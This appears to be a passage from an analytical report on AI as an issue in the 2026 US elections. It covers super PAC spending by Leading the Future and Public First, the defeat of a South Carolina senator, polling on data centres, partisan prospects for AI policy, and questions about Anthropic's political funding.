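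The primary was also expensive for Public First. The $15 million it spent was nearly a quarter of its reported election spending, and its candidate lost. Critics of counter-mobilisation could fairly cite this cost, because even when the industry fails to defeat the safety movement, it can force safety donors to spend money on television advertisements that they might have spent on research.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

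Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Two of its affiliated groups spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the source. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

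Her loss is not evidence that the industry's money hurt her. Much of it arrived in the final weeks because she already seemed likely to lose, and she might have lost by more without it.

Her support for data centres may have lost her votes, though the national swing alone could explain the defeat. Democrats also took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Andrews had other technology policies, including phone-free schools and better protection for children online, so a voter who supported her for any of these was not necessarily worried about superintelligence.

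### What voters said about AI

Exit polls found a good deal of hostility to AI. Two thirds of voters told NBC News that AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76% of voters in the same poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. It also reports that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters also sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

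Other figures make AI look much less important. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. Both polls can be right, because a voter can call many issues major but Cygnal apparently counted only each voter's main one. Voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Vice President Vance blamed the Republican losses on the war in Iran and its effects on the economy.

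Pollsters also had an incentive to produce results their clients would like. A survey for Climate Power, an environmental group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

The survey that Talking Points Memo describes found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates to Republican ones by 48% to 25%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This does not prove that the issue won votes, since people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, which suggests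 a limit to the effect.

None of these results measures fear of extinction. In the August survey, only 13% of respondents expressed even a general distrust of AI or the industry when explaining their views on data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, who is trying to recruit conservatives to help prevent AI catastrophe, said after the election that data centres stood for voters' fears about jobs and energy prices. He did not mention extinction, although he could have claimed the result for his own cause.

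Neither side had campaigned much on the risk of extinction from AI, so the election cannot show whether that argument persuades voters. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported in February that safety and transparency groups were presenting AI as a threat to jobs, children and the environment. By August, the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 advertisements, most of which did not discuss AI as an issue. Fortune (2026) reported in March that industry groups in the Illinois primaries had instead promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies.

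The message may have contributed indirectly. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School thinks that AI executives' warnings about job losses and other risks reinforced people's anxieties. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, used his victory speech to condemn "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. His line is mainly an attack on the rich, so it works even for listeners who do not believe the warning, and it is weak evidence that voters wanted a policy against extinction.

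### A cause for one party or both

The result increases the risk that AI safety becomes a Democratic cause in Congress. Democrats won while attacking the technology industry, and some now describe their victory as a mandate to restrain it. Both networks lost most of the Republicans they supported in close races. Public First still has Republican allies, such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But many House Republicans who kept their seats represent districts where Trump is popular, and they have little reason to defy him. Trump did not change course after the election, and days later he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

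Republican candidates have a reason to move in the other direction. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's promise to "beat China" had failed where it badly needed to succeed. According to Persily, there was also little partisan difference among the areas that voted to restrict data centres. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

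If Republicans decide that friendliness to AI companies lost them the election, the parties could move closer together on AI policy. That seems more likely on electricity bills and children's safety than on limits to the most advanced models, because if voters punished Republicans over AI, it was over those first two issues. Republicans could instead blame the war, which would let them leave their AI policy unchanged.

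### Anthropic's money and independence

When accused of serving the industry, AI safety groups have long pointed out that most companies oppose them. That answer became harder to use once Anthropic began funding their side in elections. White told KERA News that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Before the donation, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, and the donation gives that accusation more substance.

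Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The restriction gives less protection than it appears to, because a group that has one donor paying for its lobbying and public education can ask other donors to pay for its campaigns. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million, under 2% of what Public First says it spent.

Funding from a company does not make a policy wrong, and rules that bind every leading developer would bind Anthropic too. The deeper problem is that a network with such funding is unlikely to support stopping the most advanced AI work, as MIRI and PauseAI want, because that would end much of Anthropic's business. Public First instead wants stronger safeguards on an industry that continues to grow, and NDTV Profit calls both it and the rival network "unabashed promoters of AI". If the public learns about AI safety mainly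 from Public First's advertisements, it may come to believe that safety means careful development by responsible companies, which is roughly how Anthropic describes its own work.

No poll seems to have tested whether voters trust safety groups less when they learn about this money. The Illinois primaries suggest that they might, since the AI and crypto industries' spending became controversial there even though the advertisements rarely mentioned either industry. Other funders could reduce the problem. Rutinel also had $977,000 in support from a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, though money from a second billionaire only partly answers the charge that rich donors control the movement. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, ran its own campaigns for stronger rules.

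### After the vote

Carson called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expects AI safety to be a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Leading the Future says it will spend in that election too. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate and advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

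His remark explains why the network may value its easy victories. A group that wants to prevent a law needs only enough allies to block or weaken it, and contributing to safe candidates can help get them to listen. These allies may not be reliable, though. After the election, Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest recipients of the network's support, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

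Some Democrats have promised quick action. Representative Greg Casar wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority for the House, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas for technology executives. The party's leaders have been less specific. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, listed his plans at a conference in Denver, including Medicaid, abortion rights and a ban on share trading by members of Congress. Sprunt's account in *'We can't let them down'* does not mention AI among them. The list also included overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court ruling that removed limits on political spending by companies and unions. Overturning it could restrict Public First as much as Leading the Future.
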